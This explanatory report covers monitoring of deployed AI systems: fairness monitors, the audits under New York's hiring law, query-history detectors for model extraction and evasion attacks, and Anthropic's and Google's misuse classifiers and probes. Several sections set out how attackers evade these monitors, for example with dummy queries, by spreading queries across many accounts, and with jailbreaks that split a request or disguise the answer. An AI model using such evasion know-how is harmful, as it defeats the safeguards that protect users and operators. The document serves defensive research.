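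To prevent false alarms early on, the monitor mixes the data with a prior belief. If S people in a group had the chance of a favourable decision and F of them received it, the estimated rate is

(F + γκ) / (S + κ)

where γ is the rate the operator expects and κ is the weight of that expectation, measured in imaginary people. Suppose γ is 0.5 and κ is 24, and a company hires five of its first ten male applicants and two of its first ten female applicants. The raw gap is 30 percentage points, but the estimated rates are 50% and 41%, which would not trigger an alarm set at ten points.

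Baumeister and colleagues tested these settings on two simulated hiring systems. One accepted half of all applicants, and the other accepted 50% of men and 20% of women. The fair system caused no alarms, while the unfair one caused constant alarms after about 85 time steps. But these settings have no guarantee like the one from Ville's inequality, and the operator has to tune them on simulated data. In another simulation, of students applying for university seminars, an algorithm designed to equalise acceptance rates still triggered 1,031 alarms across 2,000 scenarios under one pair of settings.

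They also replayed real data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The data, which the news organisation ProPublica had used to investigate the tool, covered screenings in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The monitor compared error rates for Black and white defendants. The predictions covered two years, so the monitor had to wait that long before it could count anyone as not having reoffended. Less than a month later, it detected a gap of more than ten percentage points.

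In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) turned this work into a tool with live charts and a simpler way to write the rules, which shortened the rule for one half of the COMPAS test from 30 lines to 13. They also connected the tool to the EU database in which large online platforms must report their moderation decisions, and examined the Google Play Store's decisions for December 2025. Automated systems made more than 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% on weekends.

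These results come from a real service, but they are only indirect evidence of unfairness. They show whether a person or an automated system made each decision, and automated moderation could be better or worse than human moderation. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that some languages may have too few fluent moderators. The weekend pattern also seems to result from staffing.

### Missing groups, late outcomes and small samples

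All these methods require each applicant's group, which operators often don't know. US rules have long barred lenders from asking about race for most loans other than mortgages, and job applicants can decline to answer. Operators can still calculate how much the missing data could change the ratio of selection rates. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and the group with the highest selection rate has a rate of 50%. The reported ratio is 0.8. If another 25 applicants didn't state their group, and all of them belonged to the first group, its true selection rate could be from 40/125 to 65/125, depending on how many of them were selected. The ratio could then be as low as 0.64 or as high as 1.04.

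Gerchick and colleagues used this method on published audits of hiring tools. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants come from one group, 70% of the ratios they could bound might have been below 0.8. That assumption is deliberately extreme and unlikely to be true. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Another option is to estimate race from surnames and addresses, but errors in those estimates can distort the ratio.

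An operator may know group membership for only a sample of applicants. Chugg and colleagues correct for uneven sampling by giving more weight to people whom the sample under-represents. In an experiment that sampled people at different rates from four US regions, the test took longer but stayed within its limit on false alarms. The operator must know, or at least bound, how far the sample differs from the population, which is difficult when people choose whether to disclose their race.

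The four-fifths rule compares groups' selection rates, so an operator can monitor their ratio as soon as decisions are made. Measures that compare error rates require outcomes such as repayment or reoffending, which are known only later. In lending, some outcomes are never known, because a refused applicant has no chance to show whether they would have repaid. A lender can therefore check error rates only for the people it approved.

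The test's speed depends on the number of applicants in the smaller group. If a group makes up 2% of a bank's 1,000 daily applicants, the bank gets 20 pairs a day. It would take a week to detect a difference between rates of 40% and 20%, and nine months to detect one between 40% and 30%. Prior beliefs reduce false alarms in small groups but also delay true ones. Merging several small groups gives faster results, but good treatment of one group can then hide poor treatment of another.

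### The choice of measure

The four-fifths rule is one of several measures based on demographic parity, which requires similar approval rates for each group. These measures can be misleading if the groups apply for different things. Suppose a bank approves 60% of applications for car loans and 20% of applications for unsecured loans, regardless of the applicant's group. If 80% of one group apply for car loans and 80% of the other apply for unsecured loans, with the rest of each group applying for the other type, their overall approval rates are 52% and 28%, a ratio of 0.54.

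Conditional statistical parity deals with this by comparing people who applied for the same product. Baumeister and colleagues (2025) point out that someone has to decide in advance which factors are legitimate. Treating the product as a legitimate factor would hide discrimination if the bank's staff had steered one group towards unsecured loans.

Equalised odds requires the model to make each kind of error at the same rate in both groups. It can conflict with the four-fifths rule even if the model is perfect. Suppose 40% of one group and 30% of the other would repay a loan, and the bank approves exactly those people. The bank makes no errors, so it satisfies equalised odds, but its selection-rate ratio is 0.75, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. No statistical test can settle which measure the bank should use. An operator can track several, but must then split the allowance for false positives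 among their alarms.

### Whether a sudden disparity can reveal an attack

To test Hall's idea that a sudden disparity might expose an attack, suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants a day, 10% of them from one minority group, and approves 40% of each group. An insider adds a rule that rejects half of the minority applicants the model would have approved. The overall approval rate falls by only two percentage points, but the minority group's rate falls from 40% to 20%. Measuring each group separately makes the attack much easier to see, as grouping the traffic by account did.

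The betting test needs one change to catch this quickly, because the gambler loses money while the bank treats both groups equally. With k = 0.35 and approval rates of 40%, the stake typically falls to about 0.4% of its starting value after 100 pairs. If the attack began after 1,000 pairs, recovering the losses would take about 2,600 more. Chugg and colleagues' changing bets reduce this problem. The operator can also start a new stake every day and raise the alarm when any of them reaches 7,300 times its starting value. The chance of a false alarm across a year's stakes is then at most 365/7,300, or 5%, and the test needs about 410 pairs, or roughly four days, to detect the attack after it begins.

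The alarm does not identify the cause. The same fall could occur if a new advertising campaign attracted less creditworthy applicants from the minority group, or if a competitor attracted the most creditworthy ones. Chugg and colleagues' test responds the same way to a change in the model and a change in the population, because it uses only the decisions and the applicants' groups.

The operator can separate these explanations by running a stored set of old applications through the current system. If the minority group's approval rate in that set is still 40%, the applicants have probably changed. If it has fallen to 20%, the model or its code has changed. Legitimate retraining could also cause that drop, so the operator would still need to compare versions and examine the new training data. The check can miss a rule that depends on something absent from the old applications, such as a date.

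A careful attacker can avoid the alarm. Cutting the group's approval rate from 40% to 33% leaves a ratio of 0.825, so the group can lose more than a sixth of its approvals without breaking the four-fifths rule. A test for equal rates would detect this after about 570 pairs, but it would also eventually raise an alarm over any small, lasting difference between honest applicants. Hall's suggestion is a reasonable way to find crude or large attacks on a group, and it works best when the bank's approval rates were already close and stable.

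### What New York City's audits found

The best evidence of how companies test for disparate impact comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing in July 2023. According to DCWP's *AEDT FAQ*, employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless they have ensured that a bias audit was done and given the required notices. An independent auditor must calculate selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls these "disparate impact" audits because they measure only that form of bias, and only for race and gender.

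The law requires a yearly audit rather than ongoing monitoring. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and continue to use the tool.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and found 116, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The other companies did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. *Null Compliance* is named after this problem.

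Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. The 53% figure can be consistent with *Null Compliance*, in which 96% of 386 ratios from 13 reports were above 0.8, because those reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, about 70% of such reports would include at least one low ratio. A single low ratio among 30 is therefore weak evidence of bias, particularly if the group is small.

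In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removed Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants from the results. At least one audit used scores from a random-number generator instead of real applicants' scores. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so a company might publish an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions.

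Even accurate figures may not reflect how an employer uses the tool. If a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer who interviews only the top 10% could have a much larger disparity. Changes over time are also hard to trace. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some companies or auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

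Official enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the DCWP's first two years of enforcing the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

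### Rules outside New York

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact in employment, because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

Colorado and the EU have passed broader laws, but the timetables for both laws were uncertain at the end of 2025. Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, requires developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as lending and hiring. Users must review each system at least once a year. Legislators had postponed the start date from February to June 2026.

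The EU's AI Act classifies most systems for recruiting people or assessing their creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and monitor their systems after sale. The act also lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Neither the act nor the Colorado law, as passed, sets a numerical limit like the four-fifths rule, so a company that monitors its decisions continuously has to choose its own measure and alarm level.

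## Experiments with detectors that remember past queries

Hall did not test his idea of counting near-duplicate requests, but other researchers have built and tested detectors that compare each query with earlier ones. Their early experiments all used images.

### Why attacks leave a trace

An attacker who can only send inputs and read the answers has to learn about the model by trial and error. To evade an image classifier, the attacker needs a picture that looks like the original but gets a different label. The attacker tries many slightly altered copies to find which changes move the picture toward a wrong label, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) points out that this keeps the queries close together. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues,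 2020) found that consecutive queries in three attacks were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of benign images.

Someone who wants to copy a model needs inputs that cover as much of its behaviour as possible. Some extraction attacks start from a few real examples and generate synthetic ones at controlled distances from them. Others send thousands of unrelated images collected from the web. A single query may look ordinary, but the whole set differs from what a customer would send.

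Some evasion attacks leave no trace of this kind, because the attacker does the trial and error on a private substitute model and sends only the finished input. Chen and colleagues recommend combining their detector, which cannot catch these attacks, with a model trained to resist such inputs.

### PRADA: the distribution of distances

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) built a detector for extraction attacks that examines each client's queries separately. It relies on the fact that distances between random points in a bounded space approximately follow a normal distribution. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest client's images to follow a similar distribution. An attacker who places synthetic images at a fixed distance from earlier ones produces a spike in the distribution at that distance.

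For each new query, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest stored query that the model put in the same class. It stores the new query only if that distance is large enough, which keeps the record small. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards the outliers and calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic of the rest, which is close to 1 for normally distributed data. PRADA raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold.

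Juuti and colleagues tested two published attacks and two of their own on models that recognise handwritten digits and German traffic signs, though they ran one of their own only on the traffic signs. On the digits, PRADA detected all three attacks with no false alarms, after 120, 130 and 5,560 queries. The slowest detection matters less than it seems to, because that attack uses random images for its first 5,000 queries and extracts a model slowly.

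Attacks were harder to detect on the traffic signs. At the threshold that gave no false alarms, PRADA detected three of the four attacks, after 430 to 5,020 queries, and missed the fourth, which was one of the new attacks. With a stricter threshold, it detected that attack after 440 queries and, for most simulated clients, raised false alarms in only 0.1% of 50-query blocks. But it raised many false alarms when a client sent a series of photographs of the same sign taken from closer and closer, as a self-driving car would. The right threshold therefore depends on how customers use the model.

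PRADA needed 1 to 30 megabytes of memory for each client who sent 6,000 queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew the threshold could avoid detection by adding at least three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. PRADA also has trouble detecting attackers who use natural images. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated such an attack by sending images from one data set to a model trained on another, and found PRADA insensitive to it.

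### The 2019 detector: distance to the nearest neighbours

Chen and colleagues designed their detector to catch evasion attacks in progress. A small neural network converts each image into 256 numbers. It is trained to give similar numbers to shifted, rotated or brightened copies of the same picture. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar past queries from the same user and averages their distances from the new one. It raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold.

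In a smaller example, suppose the network produces two numbers per image, the detector uses the three nearest neighbours, and the threshold is 1. The network maps a new query to the point (3, 4).

| Earlier queries from the account | Three smallest distances | Average | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (3, 0), (6, 8), (8, 4) | 4, 5, 5 | 4.7 | No |
| The same four, plus (3, 4) | 0, 4, 5 | 3.0 | No |
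| (0, 0), (3, 4.2), (2.8, 4), (3.3, 4.4) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes |

The second account belongs to a customer who has sent the same image twice. One repeat does not trigger the alarm, because the other two neighbours are far away. In the third account, three earlier queries are close to the new one, as they would be in an evasion attack. Using more neighbours lets the detector tolerate more repeats, but it must then collect more queries before it can raise an alarm.

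Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would cause an alarm if someone sent them all in random order. If that rate held for a single customer, 1,000 legitimate images would cause one false alarm on average, which is enough for the customer to lose the account under their scheme. They accept that a lower rate may be necessary in practice.

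The two published attacks tested eventually succeeded every time, but one caused 288 alarms over about 14,700 queries, and the other caused 6,377 over about 325,000. Both averaged about one alarm every 51 queries, which is almost the highest rate possible because the detector clears its record after each alarm and needs 50 stored queries before it can raise another.

The operator closes an account at each alarm, so the attacker has to open as many accounts as there are alarms. Chen and colleagues then adapted the attacks to their own detector. The most effective version triggered 97 alarms and succeeded in 76% of trials.

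Storing a user's past queries was cheap. At the time, Google's image-recognition service let a user send at most 10.8 million queries in 100 hours. The detector could store that many in 5.5 gigabytes, which Chen and colleagues priced at no more than 14 cents a month.

### Blacklight: shared fingerprints

Li and colleagues also wanted to stop evasion attacks, but their detector, Blacklight, uses fingerprints instead of distance calculations and keeps one record for all users. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Blacklight rounds these coarsely so that tiny changes disappear, then takes every run of 20 consecutive values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs. It hashes each run with a secret random value, which produces a number that reveals nothing useful about the run. Blacklight sorts these numbers and keeps the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.

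Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so the fingerprint usually stays almost the same. Blacklight flags a new image if its fingerprint shares more than 25 of its 50 numbers with any stored fingerprint. It can find matches by looking up the numbers in a table, and the search takes about the same time however many fingerprints it has stored.

The tests covered five attacks on four image datasets: handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Blacklight detected every attack, after an average of 2 to 48 queries depending on the attack and the dataset. When it also rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign test images. Storing a million fingerprints took about 2 gigabytes.

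On CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged between 69% and almost 100% of each attack's queries, compared with less than 2% for the 2019 detector. Most of this difference arises because the 2019 detector clears its record after an alarm, on the assumption that closing the account ends the attack. When Li and colleagues let attackers continue from another account, 78% to 100% of attacks got past the 2019 detector.

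Blacklight performed worse when attackers could make more visible changes to the image. When Li and colleagues quadrupled the permitted change, the detection rate for two of the five attacks fell to 40%. Requiring only 15 matching numbers instead of 25 raised one of these rates to 95% but left the other at 40%. At this lower threshold, 0.74% of honest users' images caused false alarms. Li and colleagues also estimated that if an attacker waited for the operator to clear the record each day, the fastest attack would take about three years.

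The false-positive rates are probably lower than they would be on a public service, because standard test sets contain few near-duplicates. Many users of a public service might upload the same popular photograph or company logo, and Blacklight would flag every copy after the first.

### VarDetect: a learned summary of each user

In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tried to catch the extraction attackers that PRADA misses. Their detector, VarDetect, uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into numbers (here 32) that follow a chosen distribution. They trained it to put the provider's own training images in one region and noisy versions of them in another, so they needed no examples of real attacks.

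VarDetect keeps a user's latest 100 queries and uses the maximum mean discrepancy to compare their distribution with that of the training images. If the discrepancy exceeds a threshold, VarDetect raises an alarm. Grosse and colleagues had earlier applied the same measure to groups of hostile inputs.

Pal and colleagues ran 12 attacks against models that recognise clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. The attacks used random synthetic images, altered copies of real images, or unrelated photographs. At a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect detected a representative attack of each kind on all three data sets. It raised no alarm for honest users, even those who sent kinds of clothing, digits or signs missing from the training data. At a threshold of 0.25, it raised alarms for these users on two data sets. At a threshold of 1, it missed the unrelated photographs on two data sets.

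These results show only whether each kind of simulated user caused an alarm, so they do not give a false-positive rate for a large population of customers. The user's record has to fill up before any alarm is possible, so detection takes at least 100 queries. Storing 100 summaries of 32 numbers should take about 13 kilobytes per user.

Blocking users at the first alarm protected the models unevenly. Attackers using unrelated photographs and a budget of 100,000 queries could copy the traffic-sign model with 94% accuracy without a detector, but only 7% when VarDetect blocked them. For attackers using altered copies of real images, accuracy on the clothing data fell only from 85% to 76%. These attackers start with some genuine images, which probably resemble normal queries and improve the copy a lot before the alarm.

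The dilution bound also matters within a single account. VarDetect detected nearly all attackers whose queries made up 15% of an account's traffic, but on the clothing data it missed those whose queries made up 5%. An attacker limited to 15% has to send almost seven queries in total for each useful one.

Researchers have since defeated several of these four detectors with adaptive attacks.

### Many accounts and shared records

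PRADA, VarDetect and the 2019 detector keep a separate record for each user, so an attacker can evade them by using enough accounts. The 2019 detector, for instance, cannot raise an alarm until an account has 50 stored queries, so an attack with 14,700 queries split evenly among 294 accounts would raise none. The protection therefore depends on how hard accounts are to get. Chen and colleagues assume that the operator asks for something like a credit card or phone number, but operators of live services have found large networks of coordinated accounts.

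Blacklight's shared record avoids this problem because it does not matter which account sends a query. However, its response to one user depends on what other users have sent. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed that this can reveal other people's queries. Acting as ordinary users, they sent 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to a model protected by Blacklight. They then submitted the same images again, mixed with 1,000 new ones, and used Blacklight's rejections to identify which images had already been sent, without any errors.

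To use this method, a snooper needs a copy of the image, or something very close to it, but the breach of privacy could still be serious. An employer with a copy of a worker's medical scan, for example, could find out whether the worker had sent it to a diagnostic service. Hashing the stored images does not prevent this, because the rejection itself reveals the match. The operator could instead answer every query normally and pass matches to an analyst, but attackers would then also get the answers they need.

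Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that an operator cannot both keep users' queries private from one another and resist an attacker with many accounts. Separate records provide only the first protection. The researchers found no extraction detector that combined queries across users at the time, but warned that a version of PRADA with a shared record would have the same leak.

### Tests on language-model traffic

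Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, conclude that detectors like PRADA work well against large numbers of structured queries but may fail against attackers who imitate honest customers. They think detectors that learn users' behaviour, such as VarDetect, handle sophisticated attackers better but often need to monitor users for longer. With all of these detectors, catching more attacks means raising more false alarms. The survey also describes newer attacks that can extract image models with very few queries, which could make query monitoring less useful.

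Language models add another difficulty because extraction queries can be ordinary questions or passages of text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, look for a change in the mix of queries. Their detector converts each query into numbers that represent its meaning, groups the traffic into windows of 1,500 queries, and uses the maximum mean discrepancy to compare each window with past honest traffic. A window can contain queries from one account or many.

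Liu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of honest and hostile queries, with the hostile ones drawn from four families of extraction attack. They also adapted six older methods, including PRADA, to the same task. The table shows how often the new detector and the adapted PRADA flagged a window.

| Hostile share of the window | Liu and colleagues' detector | Adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (false positives) | 0.3% | 7.3% |
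| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The comparison is a little unfair to PRADA, because Juuti and colleagues designed it to follow one client's queries in order, and these windows mix several clients. The new detector's results are still good. On a service with a million queries a day, a false-positive rate of 0.3% would mean about two false alarms a day among 667 windows, few enough for an analyst to investigate.

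Real traffic would probably cause more false alarms. Much of the honest traffic in the tests came from a single task, such as classifying film reviews, while customers of a general chatbot ask about many subjects and change topics with the news. If a large service pooled all its users' queries, one attacker would rarely send as much as 5% of the queries in a window. Grouping queries by account would solve that problem but would again let attackers spread their queries across accounts. An alarm applies to the whole window, so someone still has to find the hostile queries in it.

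Other work aims to detect people who split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts to get forbidden help from a language model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) provides tasks for testing defences against this. Its defender tracks each user's past queries and answers under a stable account and blocks the user once enough evidence accumulates. The paper also discusses attackers who evade this tracking by rotating accounts.

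Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for attacks distributed across accounts. They first used a program to divide difficult cybersecurity tasks among agents in separate accounts. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught nearly all attacks carried out within a single conversation but only about 20% of the distributed ones.

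Their own monitor also begins by scoring each conversation for suspicion. It then assigns the conversation to a cluster of similar ones from all users, and stores it if it is suspicious. When a cluster contains enough evidence, or a single request looks suspicious enough, a language model analyzes the related conversations together to determine whether they belong to one attack. This step is slow, but about 99% of requests do not need it and have almost no extra delay.

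In simulated traffic, the new monitor caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors. Brown and colleagues also had a team that knew exactly how the monitor worked spend two months trying to defeat it, and used the results to improve it. They found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt in different accounts.

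The simulations contained 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew. A commercial service would have a far higher share, so the advantage could be much smaller. The monitor also bases some refusals on other users' conversations, which could in principle leak information about them, as Blacklight does. The risk is probably lower than with Blacklight, because a match with someone else's harmless request would not normally lead to a refusal.

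## Experiments with classifiers that read prompts and answers

Drift statistics and stateful detectors find attacks that leave a pattern across many requests, but a harmful request to a language model may leave no such pattern. Someone who wants help with a nerve agent may need only one good answer. They can ask for it from a new account, in ordinary English, and the question may look statistically like any other chemistry question. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* uses the term "direct harm" for a message that is harmful on its own, whatever came before it. A monitor has to read such a message to catch it.

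Reading a prompt does not always reveal whether the request is harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that harmful hacking requests closely resemble valuable requests from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble everyday coding questions.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

The best-documented monitors of this kind come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the monitor should block and allow. The version for chemical weapons lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. The harmless entries are essential for limiting mistaken refusals.

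A language model without refusal training then writes prompts and matching answers for every category on both lists. Other steps translate and paraphrase these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues added harmless queries from contractors and used the whole collection to train two classifiers. If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new examples.

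The input filter reads the prompt, and the output filter reads the answer while the model is writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. It can't wait for the complete answer, because a chatbot displays text as it writes and the user would already have read it.

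### What the 2025 tests found

Anthropic tested two versions, with different results. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants in an invitation-only bounty programme spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict to deploy.

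The second version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post published with the paper, reports a test on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time against Claude with the classifiers. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

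In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them succeeded on all eight, and Anthropic judged one of the four methods to be a universal jailbreak. In a later summary, Anthropic attributes this jailbreak to a "bug bounty program". The public demonstration did offer prizes, but the earlier bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak.

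Both filters seem to help block attacks. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, 14% of attacks succeeded when Claude's own training was the only defence. The input filter cut this to 2%, and adding the output filter cut it to 0.5%.

### The exchange classifier

The 2025 filters checked prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of attack that exploited this. Some attackers scattered fragments of a request through harmless text. Others got the model to word its answer so that it looked innocent without the prompt.

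These attacks also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worried about this gap because it suggests attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

The exchange classifier reads the prompt first, then reads it together with the answer as the model writes. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older pair of filters and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation because a larger model had to read every answer.

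### The cost of a cascade

A cascade reduces this cost by using a cheap classifier, the screen, to decide which exchanges an expensive one, the judge, should examine. If the screen costs s, the judge costs j and the screen passes on a share r of exchanges, the average cost is

s + rj.

Suppose the screen uses 0.1% as much computation as the main model and sends 2% of exchanges to a judge that uses 30% as much. The cascade adds 0.1% + 0.02 × 30% = 0.7% to the main model's computation, compared with 30% if the judge read every exchange. If the screen sent 10% of exchanges to the judge, the cascade would add 3.1%.

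A false alarm from the screen uses some computation but does not cause a refusal, so the operator can make the screen very sensitive. High sensitivity is necessary because an attack that the screen misses never reaches the judge. If the screen sends 98% of attacks to the judge and the judge catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%.

An escalation rate near 2% is realistic for some tasks. Anthropic searched about 481 million internal transcripts for cases where Claude had reached the internet during tests. A simple scan for signs such as public web addresses picked out 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed.

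Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade used a screen about a third the size of the judge and sent the judge about 10% of exchanges. It found attacks about as well as the single exchange classifier with less than a fifth of the computation. Because the screen read every exchange, it accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computation. They needed a less computationally intensive screen to reduce the total much further.

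### The probe and the ensemble

They replaced it with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model already computes as it processes each token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total suggests harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations.

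Training a probe to work during an answer is difficult because it must score every token, while each label applies to a whole exchange and most harmful answers begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word is less likely to cause an alarm. They also give more weight in training to the tokens where the probe's score for harm is highest. This reduces the influence of the harmless opening of a harmful answer on training and increases the influence of strong false alarms in harmless exchanges.

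On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a classifier trained from Haiku 4.5. The system then calculates

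final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose a positive score means "block", the probe gives 2, and the classifier gives −3. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the answer continues, although the probe alone would have stopped it.

### Checking the 2026 figures

The paper compares four systems, each measured on live traffic and by red-teaming.

| System | Computation (older filters = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
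|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and ensemble | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real requests without controlling the answers. The figure includes any harmful requests the system flagged, so it is slightly higher than the rate of mistaken refusals. At this rate, a service with a million exchanges a day would refuse 500, and most of those would probably be harmless because attackers are rare.

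In the paper's own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, while compute use fell much more. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from the small sample in 2025 and a system with different rules.

Anthropic's summary gives the figure of roughly 1% extra computation, calculated for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The paper gives this only as a share of the computation the older filters used, 3.5%. If those filters used about 23.7% as much computation as the model, as in 2025, the extra computation would be about 0.8% of the model's, which roughly agrees with Anthropic's figure.

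### Google's probes and OpenAI's monitors

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on prompts only and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they instructed to classify the same prompts. Their findings informed the probes Google deployed in its Gemini models.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Main probe | Simple linear probe |
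|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks disguised by a language model missed | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

The simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. Some of the long prompts contained around 900,000 tokens of computer code, so a harmful request of 100 tokens would make up about 0.01% of the average. The same dilution hides a small attack in a day's traffic. The main probe averages its scores over runs of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because they contain more runs. One related design missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

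Google also tested a cascade in which the probe classified the clear cases and passed uncertain ones to Flash. It had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, and the error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of prompts. The margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so an operator with other priorities might prefer another design.

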